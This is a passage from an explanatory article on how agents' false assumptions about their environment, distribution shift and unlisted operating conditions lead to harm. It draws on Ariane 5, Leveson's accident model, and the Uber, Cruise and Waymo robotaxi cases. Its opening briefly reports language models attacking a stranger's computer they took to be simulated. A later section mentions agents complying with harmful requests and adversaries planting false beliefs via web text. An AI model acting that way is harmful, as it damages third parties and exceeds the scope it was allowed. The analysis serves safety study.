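# When an AI's assumptions about its situation are false: context boundaries, distribution shift and the harm that follows

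## What an agent assumes about its situation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and chooses actions that affect them. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that book travel for people. Because an agent can't observe all of its environment and its designers can't foresee all of it, its behaviour relies on assumptions, such as that the camera still points forward, that a valve showing "open" is open, or that a database named "test" holds nothing anyone needs. These assumptions are usually true, but when they are false, an agent that works exactly as designed can steer a rocket to destruction, or attack a stranger's computer because it wrongly treats the computer as simulated, as language models did in 2026.

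The standard terms "agent" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for what it does. Engineers call the same pair the controller and the plant. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, so an agent can be wrong about its own camera just as it can be wrong about the weather.

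An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle in which the policy turns the agent's internal state into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before acting again. Training adjusts the policy, over many such cycles or on recorded data, so that it earns more reward. Deployment is the use of the trained policy.

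An agent's assumed situation is everything its behaviour takes for granted about its environment, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Some of these assumptions come from its designers. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told that if a fault appeared anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. That instruction makes sense if the plant is running steadily. But the computer received a low-oil signal from a gearbox just after catalyst had been added to the reactor, when the flow of cooling water was only beginning to rise. The computer froze the controls, the water flow stayed low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air, even though every component had worked as specified.

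An agent also picks up assumptions from training, without anyone having to state them. If a walking robot learns in a simulator where the floor always has the same friction, nothing in training rewards it for checking friction, and it develops a gait that suits that floor. The assumption that other floors will be the same is somewhere in the numbers that make up the robot's policy, so an inspector can't point to a line of code or a sentence in a specification that states it.

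The agent forms its other assumptions as it runs. "Belief" here means whatever the agent's internal state records about the world, such as an estimated speed or a note that a file has been saved. For agents built on language models, much of this information arrives as text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such agents as pursuing goals that users often give in ordinary language, with tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers. The prompt, meaning the instructions and background that the model receives before it starts, may include a statement that the files are copies or that the network is a practice range, and the model may have no other evidence at that point. A sentence in a prompt is therefore both part of the writer's specification and evidence the agent uses to judge its situation.

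*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that developers must safely design an agent's prompts, tools and environment as well as the underlying model. It cites studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots. These comparisons are good evidence that the same model behaves differently in different surroundings, but weaker evidence about the effect of false statements in prompts, which they do not isolate.

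Every system also has a context boundary, the limit of the conditions in which its makers designed or trained it to behave acceptably, or tested that it does. The system's assumptions about its situation should hold inside this boundary, but nobody has checked whether they hold outside it.

### The gap between the assumed and the actual environment

The problem has a compact formal statement. Let M′ be the environment that the designer or the training process assumed, and M the one in which the agent actually runs. Write V(π, M) for the value of a policy π in M: the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. Training finds π′, the best policy for M′. The best policy for M is some other policy, π*. The loss from the false assumption is then

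V(π*, M) − V(π′, M).

Both terms refer to the actual environment. The loss is what the agent gives up there by having prepared for somewhere else.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a toy example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, on a low battery, recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, and then a person has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. The chapter leaves the probabilities as letters, so the following figures are invented. Searching brings in 2 cans on average, and waiting brings in 0.5. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it low half the time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

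Suppose the designers believe that a search on a low battery succeeds nine times in ten. The best policy would then be to always search, which would be worth 16.5 starting from a high battery. But the battery is old, and such a search succeeds only two times in ten, so always searching is worth 5.8. The best policy with this battery is to recharge whenever it runs low, which is worth 13.8, so the false assumption leads to a loss of 8.0. The result is 10.7 below the designers' estimate, but 2.7 of that gap exists because the estimate was higher than any policy could achieve with this battery.

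If the true figure is 85 in 100, the designers' model is still wrong, but always searching is still the best policy, so the loss is zero. If they instead expect the old battery and get the good one, the robot recharges too often and forgoes 2.7. That is a loss in the formal sense, but it is only a missed opportunity, and nobody ever has to rescue the robot.

How large can the loss get? Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, answer a neighbouring question first, namely how far apart the value of one fixed policy can be in two environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let γ be the discount factor (0.9 for the robot), ρ the largest error in the expected reward of a step, and ε the largest error in the probabilities of what comes next, added up over all next states. The difference in value is at most

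1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

The argument is based on how much probability the two environments place on the same states. This overlap is at least 1 − ε/2 after one step and at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps. Only the reward error matters within the overlap, but outside it the agent could, at worst, lose all the reward.

The loss from using π′ instead of π* is at most twice the formula's bound on the error in a single policy's estimated value. π′ looks at least as good as π* in the assumed environment, so π* can do better in the actual environment only if the model's estimate is too low for π*, too high for π′, or both, with each error within the formula's bound.

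Small errors add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent knows the rewards exactly and ε = 0.02, so its model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to about 8 per cent of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, where the agent looks roughly ten times as far ahead, the estimate can be off by up to about half the maximum. Lobel and Parr prove that their formula cannot be tightened, using a pair of two-state environments whose difference in value exactly equals the bound. In one of them, the agent can fall into a state that yields no reward and that it can never leave. If the agent has no alternative action there, a correct model would improve its prediction but not its reward.

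### What turns a false assumption into harm

A false assumption causes harm only when an action depends on it and nothing downstream absorbs the error. The can-collecting robot with the 85-in-100 battery has a false model, but the error does not affect its choice. If the robot with the old battery had a separate circuit that sent it home at a fixed charge, whatever its policy selected, it would still make the bad decision, but nobody would have to go and fetch it.

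*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. In practice nobody can close the reality gap fully, but a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer successfully. The direction of the simulator's error also matters when a policy must keep some expected quantity, such as damage, below a limit. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), the error reduces the safety margin only if the simulator underestimates that quantity.

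### Ariane 5

The best-documented case is the loss of the first Ariane 5, a European launch rocket whose software did no learning. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends them to the main computer. Before launch, the unit aligns itself by finding the vertical and true north, and the calculation is valid only if the rocket is standing still at a known place. Ariane 4's engineers let the alignment run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, so that they could restart the countdown after a late hold without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes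 or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

For about 40 seconds after lift-off, the alignment code ran as if the climbing rocket were stationary. It had done the same on Ariane 4. The code's results were meaningless in flight, but the false assumption had no consequences over repeated Ariane 4 launches because the flight did not depend on those results.

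One of those results, the horizontal bias, rises with the rocket's horizontal velocity. The code converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had examined such conversions and found seven variables at risk of overflowing. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent. They had reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep those three values small. That was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The investigators found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to test the reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

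The conversion failed in the backup unit 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down the processor. That rule itself assumed that faults are random hardware breakdowns, so a second unit would still be healthy. The active unit ran identical software on the same motion and stopped about 0.05 seconds later. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's press summary, calls the two failures simultaneous. As it stopped, the active unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

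No hardware in either unit had failed. At least three false assumptions combined, about the size of a number, the kind of fault that stops a processor, and the meaning of the bits arriving at the main computer. At each point, a modest precaution could have contained the error. The conversion could have had a guard, the units could have gone on sending their best estimate (as the Inquiry Board later recommended), and the main computer could have rejected data that was not flight data.

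A ground test that fed the inertial reference units data from the predicted Ariane 5 flight would also have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992. The investigators accepted the reasons as technically valid, among them the limited precision of the artificial test signals, but still judged that the project had taken a definite risk in treating the units as proven by earlier qualification and use on Ariane 4. They recommended, among other measures, a review of all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies.

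The cause of this accident is unusually well established. Investigators recovered both units near the launch pad, read their memories, and reproduced the failure in a simulation using the actual trajectory. A learned policy has no comparable line of code for investigators to find.

### Accidents as mismatches between model and process

Leveson's general account of accidents covers Ariane 5. It starts from a result in control theory that any controller, human or automatic, must contain a model of the thing it controls. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while the model for air traffic control is enormous. Every such model contains how the variables should relate, what their values are now, and how the process can change. The controller uses this process model to choose its actions and feedback to keep the model current. Accidents happen when the model and the process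 do not match, because the controller then issues commands that suit the model instead of the process. In one of Leveson's examples, software raised an aircraft's landing gear because it had no record that the plane was on the ground.

A process model can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong later because feedback is missing, inaccurate, badly processed or late. On Ariane 5, Leveson places the mismatch in the attitude-control software, whose model of the rocket's orientation became false when it read an error message as data. The unchanged alignment code belongs to a different category, in which one part of a system changes but another part that should have changed with it does not. The first false assumption arose in flight, while the second came from the designers years before.

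Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the scheme to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a change of catalyst, and the procedure included warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. The mixture reacted and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The same change of catalyst and the same false belief had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, but without an explosion, because conditions there happened to be different.

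A weakness of this account is that after nearly any accident, an investigator can find a person or system whose model was wrong. Leveson's 2004 claim that such mismatches are the most common source of accidents rests on worked cases, not a count. She discusses a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, in which a pilot typed R into the flight computer, expecting a beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to describe what connected the pilot's intention to the wrong entry, from a slip in crew procedure to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each explains the sequence completely. Finding a false assumption therefore does not show that it was the cause, or the cause most worth fixing.

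### Neighbouring problems

An agent with an accurate picture of its situation can still do damage if it has the wrong objective. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and so learns to capture them even at the cost of the game, although its model of the board is accurate. Lobel and Parr's formula uses separate symbols for the two kinds of error, ρ for errors in the model of reward and ε for errors in the model of how the world changes. The Ariane 5 failure was entirely of the second kind, because the rocket's objective of holding the planned course was correct.

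Lack of skill is a separate problem, since a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express this distinction mathematically. They compare each action an agent takes in deployment with the best action available there, add up the value lost over an episode, and compare the total with the same quantity averaged over training. The difference has two parts, one due to the change of environment and the other due to learning from limited experience. More training episodes lower the upper bound on the learning part but not the bound on the environmental part. The environmental bound grows with the distance between the two environments. It is proportional to the length of an episode for a change in starting conditions, and to the square of that length for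 a change in how the world responds. Their experiments agreed with the theory's predictions, including the harm from shifts, but used only two small grid worlds, in which an agent drives a taxi or walks along a cliff edge.

An adversary can also plant a false belief, with a forged sensor signal or a misleading sentence on a web page. The agent's error then has the same form as an accidental one, but the odds change. An attacker picks the error because it does damage, so its rarity in ordinary use is no reason to discount it. Leveson argues in the 2026 paper that hazard analysis can treat deliberate and accidental causes alike, since the scenario and the loss are the same. That seems right for designing barriers, but the remedies still differ. Verifying who sent a message protects against a forger but not against a genuine sender that is wrong, as on Ariane 5, where the main computer received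 bad data from the correct unit.

False assumptions also differ from distribution shift, which is a difference between training and use in the probabilities of situations or of their outcomes. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the can-collecting robot's owners measure the ageing battery and recompute the policy, the environment has shifted but nobody believes anything false. The pacemakers in Leveson's 2004 paper are harder to classify because the false assumption was in the safety case, outside the device. The safety analysis assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in a doctor's office during programming. It no longer held once doctors began to implant the pacemakers in children, but a pacemaker need not store any belief about its wearer's age.

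An assumption can also be false when the operating environment hasn't changed. Leveson gives the example of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator wrongly confirmed that it had. The designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not the valve's position, so it was just as ambiguous on the days when the valve worked.

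## Operating limits and the assumptions of self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars put some of their assumptions about the car's situation in writing, as its operational design domain. J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International, defines this domain as the conditions a system is specifically designed to handle. These can include places, weather, times of day, and kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. The standard also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, needs no human to take over as long as it stays inside its domain.

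ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard numbered 34503, gives developers a common format. It groups conditions into scenery (whatever has a fixed location), environmental conditions (weather, light, data connection) and dynamic elements (other road users and the car itself). A short statement for an imaginary airport shuttle, with rain and speed figures borrowed from the standard's own illustrations, could read:

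- Scenery: mapped main roads between the station and the airport, no roundabouts.
- Environmental conditions: daylight or street lighting, rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour.
- Dynamic elements: cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The shuttle drives at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h in rain.

A statement like this can be checked. Operators can use a rain gauge to tell whether the shuttle may run, and testers can try to start it in a downpour to see whether it stays off.

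ISO 34503 distinguishes a self-driving car's design domain, the listed conditions it is designed to handle, from its target operational domain, the real conditions where it will operate. Developers should compare the two before deployment. According to the standard, no design domain will in practice cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so the car also needs a fallback for when it leaves the listed conditions.

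When a domain includes a zone, everything inside the zone counts as part of the domain unless the authors exclude it, and the car should be able to handle all of it. The shuttle's statement therefore covers a pedestrian lying in the road and a power cut that darkens the traffic lights, whether or not its authors thought of either.

### Hazards without a fault

Conventional safety engineering for cars looks for malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a broken wire. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, meaning that either the specification is inadequate for what the car will meet, or a component meets its specification but doesn't perform well enough, like a camera that can't make out a dark coat at night. The Ariane 5 software would be a case of inadequate specification. The software company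 itemis points out that a second camera of the same type only duplicates the weakness of the first, much as Ariane's backup unit failed on the same number as the active one.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system behaves safely in them. If a known scenario is unsafe, engineers can work on the function until it is safe. They can't write a test for a scenario nobody has identified, so they search for unknown unsafe scenarios through driving and simulation and estimate how much they have missed. *Automotive Industry Insights*, published by the industry standards association ASAM, describes the goal as evidence that the system is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown unsafe ones. ISO 21448 has a separate clause on evaluating that remaining risk.

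Test driving is a slow way to show that a dangerous scenario is rare. If the scenario turns up at random once in every N miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in m miles is e^(−m/N). To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is rarer than once in N miles, a fleet has to drive about 3N miles without meeting it. That is a lot of driving if N is in the tens of millions, and the calculation assumes that the testers would recognise the scenario when they saw it.

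### Declared, enforced and unnoticed boundaries

A self-driving car's context boundaries can be declared, enforced or unnoticed. A declared boundary is stated in the car's written operating domain. An enforced boundary is built into the software, so the operator can't choose to ignore it. An unnoticed boundary is a condition that safe behaviour depends on but nobody has identified, so it isn't documented or checked.

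Uber's test cars in Arizona had both declared and enforced boundaries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company limited testing around Tempe to speeds of up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, excluding highways. It allowed testing in any lighting, but not in heavy rain, snowfall or accumulated snow. The self-driving software could be engaged only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The weather limits were not enforced in the same way, and the person in the driver's seat was responsible for following them.

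### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The road was dry and lit, it was on a mapped route, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph, so it was inside every declared limit. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report, reconstructs what the software recorded:

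| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
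| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software made errors in predicting her movement. It based an object's likely goal on its label. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but it gave an object labeled "other" no goal and assumed it would stay where it was. The software also used an object's past positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. Each new label therefore made it treat the woman as a new object with no history, and it never used her more than four seconds of steady movement across the road to predict that she was crossing.

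The software never labeled her a pedestrian. The label might have helped, but the software would still have assigned her no goal, because it assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from measured speed, and only if it kept the label long enough. The NTSB says the design made no provision for jaywalkers.

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds steering could no longer avoid her. This made the situation an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software did not brake for one second, which gave it time to recheck the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary hard braking. The operator got no alert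 when the delay began. When it ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking only to make a collision less severe. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car slowed slightly before impact, mostly for a right turn at the next junction.

The one-second delay probably wasn't decisive, although it has drawn much of the attention. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 35. The preceding four seconds mattered more. Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software that, among other improvements, kept an object's history when its label changed.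 Uber reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it already knew about, so it is better evidence of what went wrong in this crash than of the new software's general safety.

Uber's design also relied on an attentive operator. The operator in Tempe looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB named her distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off in automated mode because the Volvo and Uber radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated its braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit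 her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, although people at the company knew about the hazard. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and that their training covered it. But no one had turned that knowledge into a requirement on the software or a limit on where it drove. The fleet's earlier crashes gave little warning of the problem, since in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

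### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes in a report that Cruise (2024) released with an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

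The Cruise car tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately. About five seconds before it hit her, the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either path conflicted with the car's own route, not whether the two might hit each other. It thus assumed that other road users would keep to their separate courses. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, which Exponent calculated was also the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

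Whether this first impact was avoidable depends on the standard used. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, since people take more than a second to react. But in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who worked from the published investigations, argues that the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than humans, and that seeing a pedestrian stuck in traffic and then struck by another vehicle a few feet away should have been enough warning. Cruise staff had called tracking a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical". That may be fair as a forecast of how often it would happen, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave it out of the design, because crashes between other vehicles and pedestrians are an ordinary hazard of city driving.

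The dragging is the clearer case of a false assumption. After a collision, the software chose a response based partly on where the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. Just before impact, the woman was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the lidar (laser sensors that measured distance). Only a raised leg was in view, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

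The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a valid stopping place. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest. By the time remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact, it was already pulling over. It reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. The software eventually stopped the car because the wheels were turning at different rates, which put the vehicle into a degraded state. Koopman notes that the pull-over might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

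The car pulled over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stop away from traffic. Koopman points out that the name does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. This fallback assumed that the space under the car was empty and that a live traffic lane was the main danger. Pulling over is sensible when those assumptions hold, but with a person under the car, staying stopped in the lane was far safer.

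Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and Koopman classes the problem as a functional insufficiency. The mislabelled map edge fits that category less well, since it was an error in the data. Correct labelling might have kept the car still that night, but the software would still have been wrong about where the woman was.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur from this flaw once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5 and 39 per cent, so a clean record until then would not have been surprising. Ruling out the higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 30 million miles without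 such a collision, and ruling out the lower rate about 300 million. Cruise produced its estimate in about three weeks from old driving data and simulation, but only after the crash, when its engineers knew what to look for.

### School buses and dark traffic lights

In September 2025 a car from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta, then drove around it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including some times after Waymo had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles.

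This scenario was easy to foresee, since stopped school buses are routine on American streets and learner drivers study the rule. Under ISO 21448, it was a known scenario in which performance fell short, and adding "school buses" to the written domain would not have changed how the car behaved. The Austin incidents after the update show why a developer has to measure a repair on the road.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put traffic signals out of action across much of the city, and Waymo cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that they could proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution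 early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

The designers had foreseen dark signals and given the car a reasonable rule for them. The failure came from a false assumption about the fleet, that only a few cars would need help at once. A document describing a single car's surroundings has no obvious place for an assumption about the whole fleet.

### Would a better list have helped?

The Tempe crash best supports the view that a well-written operating domain would prevent these failures. If Uber's engineers had written down that the cars could operate only where pedestrians crossed at crosswalks, anyone could have checked that condition against the test route, and the operators already knew that pedestrians there crossed elsewhere. Uber would then have had to improve the prediction software, choose other roads or slow the cars down. After the crash, it did improve the software, and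 it resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

Before a condition can go on the list, someone has to realise that the software depends on it. People ordinarily describe driving in terms of light, weather and type of road, so those conditions are easily included. The crosswalk assumption was in the rules for assigning goals to labelled objects, and a person filling in a form about road conditions had no reason to look there.

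The 2023 San Francisco crash is a harder case, because foresight alone would not have made a list of excluded conditions useful. Even if Cruise had thought to exclude a pedestrian being thrown in front of the bumper, it could not have kept its cars away from that event as it could keep them parked in snow, because that would have meant avoiding any street where another driver would hit someone within three seconds. The car would also have needed to detect that the excluded event had happened, and the blind spot that led to the wrong impact record would have hidden that too.

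If developers treated everything they had not listed as outside the car's operating domain, the car would stop too often, because city streets are full of unlisted things. It would then block traffic, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off, and they added the one-second delay because they feared too many false alarms.

The written domain is still useful. Both of the fatal or serious crashes described here happened on ordinary city streets, but we can't tell from such cases how many crashes the limits prevented, because a robotaxi that stays parked during a snowstorm produces no accident report. Some limits also protect against hazards that nobody has listed. For example, with the same braking force, a car going 25 mph can stop in less than a third of the distance it would need at 45 mph, whatever is in the road.

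## Distribution shift and why its size does not predict harm

A robotaxi can stay inside its written operating domain while the mix of situations around it changes, perhaps because a bar opens on its route or more people take up cycling. The size of such a distribution shift, meaning how far the probabilities have moved, is a poor guide to harm, because the harm depends on which situations have become more common and what the system does in them.

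### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose the can-collecting robot has to decide from a camera image, x, whether a can is rubbish or still in use. Call the right answer y. Write p(x) for the probability of an image and p(y | x) for the probability of an answer given the image. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three kinds of shift, which in the office could look like this:

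- Covariate shift: p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The robot trained by day and now works at night. An abandoned can is still rubbish, but the images are darker than those in training.
- Label shift: p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. After a conference, far more of the cans are rubbish, though rubbish looks the same as ever.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes but p(x) does not. The office decides that half-full cans on desks must stay until Friday. The images are the same, but some of the right answers are different.

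Under label shift, the right decision for the same image can change. Suppose 90 per cent of abandoned cans and 10 per cent of cans in use stand near the edge of a desk. On a normal day, 10 per cent of all cans are abandoned, so a can near the edge has a 50 per cent chance of being abandoned. After the conference, half of all cans are abandoned, and that chance rises to 90 per cent. A robot that still assumes 50 per cent will leave a lot of rubbish behind.

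The cause of a shift can also lie inside the machine. Hodge and colleagues' examples of covariate shift include a blurred camera and a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

### Shifts in an agent's environment

A classifier's answer usually has no effect on the next image, but an agent's action does, so there are more places where something can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five factors:

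p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the environment, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one factor changes. The office robot might start work on another floor (the starting state), or someone might knock its camera askew (observations). Its battery might age (dynamics), or a rescue might become more expensive (reward). The remaining factor is the policy's implementation. If the owners compress the policy to run on a cheaper chip, rounding may alter some of its choices.

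The first factor counts as a source of shift only at the start of an episode. A robot that reaches strange states through its own mistakes has a different problem, which the section on robots covers. Movement alone isn't a shift either, because obstacles that always move one cell per step follow a fixed rule. The dynamics shift if the obstacles begin to move two cells per step.

Two changes can mask each other in an agent's observations. In Wibowo and colleagues' example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera image is mirrored. It observes "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so its starting observations look the same as before, even though every one is now wrong. The changes may become detectable only when the agent moves and the image moves in the wrong direction.

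Wibowo and colleagues compared the five sources by training three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a target on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes they changed one mechanism and continued training for 150 more. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over the last 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
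|---|---|---|---|
| Observations: view displaced by one cell | 96 → 44 | 81 → 56 | 73 → 76 |
| Dynamics: obstacles begin to move | 96 → 80 | 81 → 59 | 73 → 46 |
| Starting state: right side instead of bottom | 96 → 55 | 81 → 72 | 73 → 59 |
| Reward: new values for moves, obstacles and target | 96 → 75 | 81 → 63 | 73 → 68 |
| Policy implementation: rounded outputs | 96 → 87 | 81 → 82 | 73 → 81 |

Displacing the view more than halved DQN's success rate but barely affected PPO's. Moving obstacles did the most damage to PPO and much less to DQN. The increases in success rate don't mean that a shift helped, because A2C and PPO did even better in runs without one. Each condition had only five runs, and many differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. The success rates are also moving averages over 50 episodes, which blurs the initial effect of each change.

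Larger benchmarks show similar reversals. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for policies that control a simulated robot hand. When testers changed the colours drastically, a method called PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its success rate and one called SGQN lost about 64 per cent. When testers moved the camera a long way, PIE-G lost 81 per cent and SGQN lost 43 per cent.

Even knowing which component changed isn't enough to predict the damage. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored slightly higher in mildly altered weather than in training, but it lost 96 per cent of its score on new road layouts. The taxonomy classifies both as changes to the starting state. A developer who reports that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" therefore tells readers very little unless they name the changes tested.

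### A limit on error in a new place

Learning theory offers a general guarantee, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove for classifiers with two possible answers. Let S be the source, where the labelled training data came from, and T the target, where the classifier will work. For every classifier h in the family H from which training can choose,

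ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

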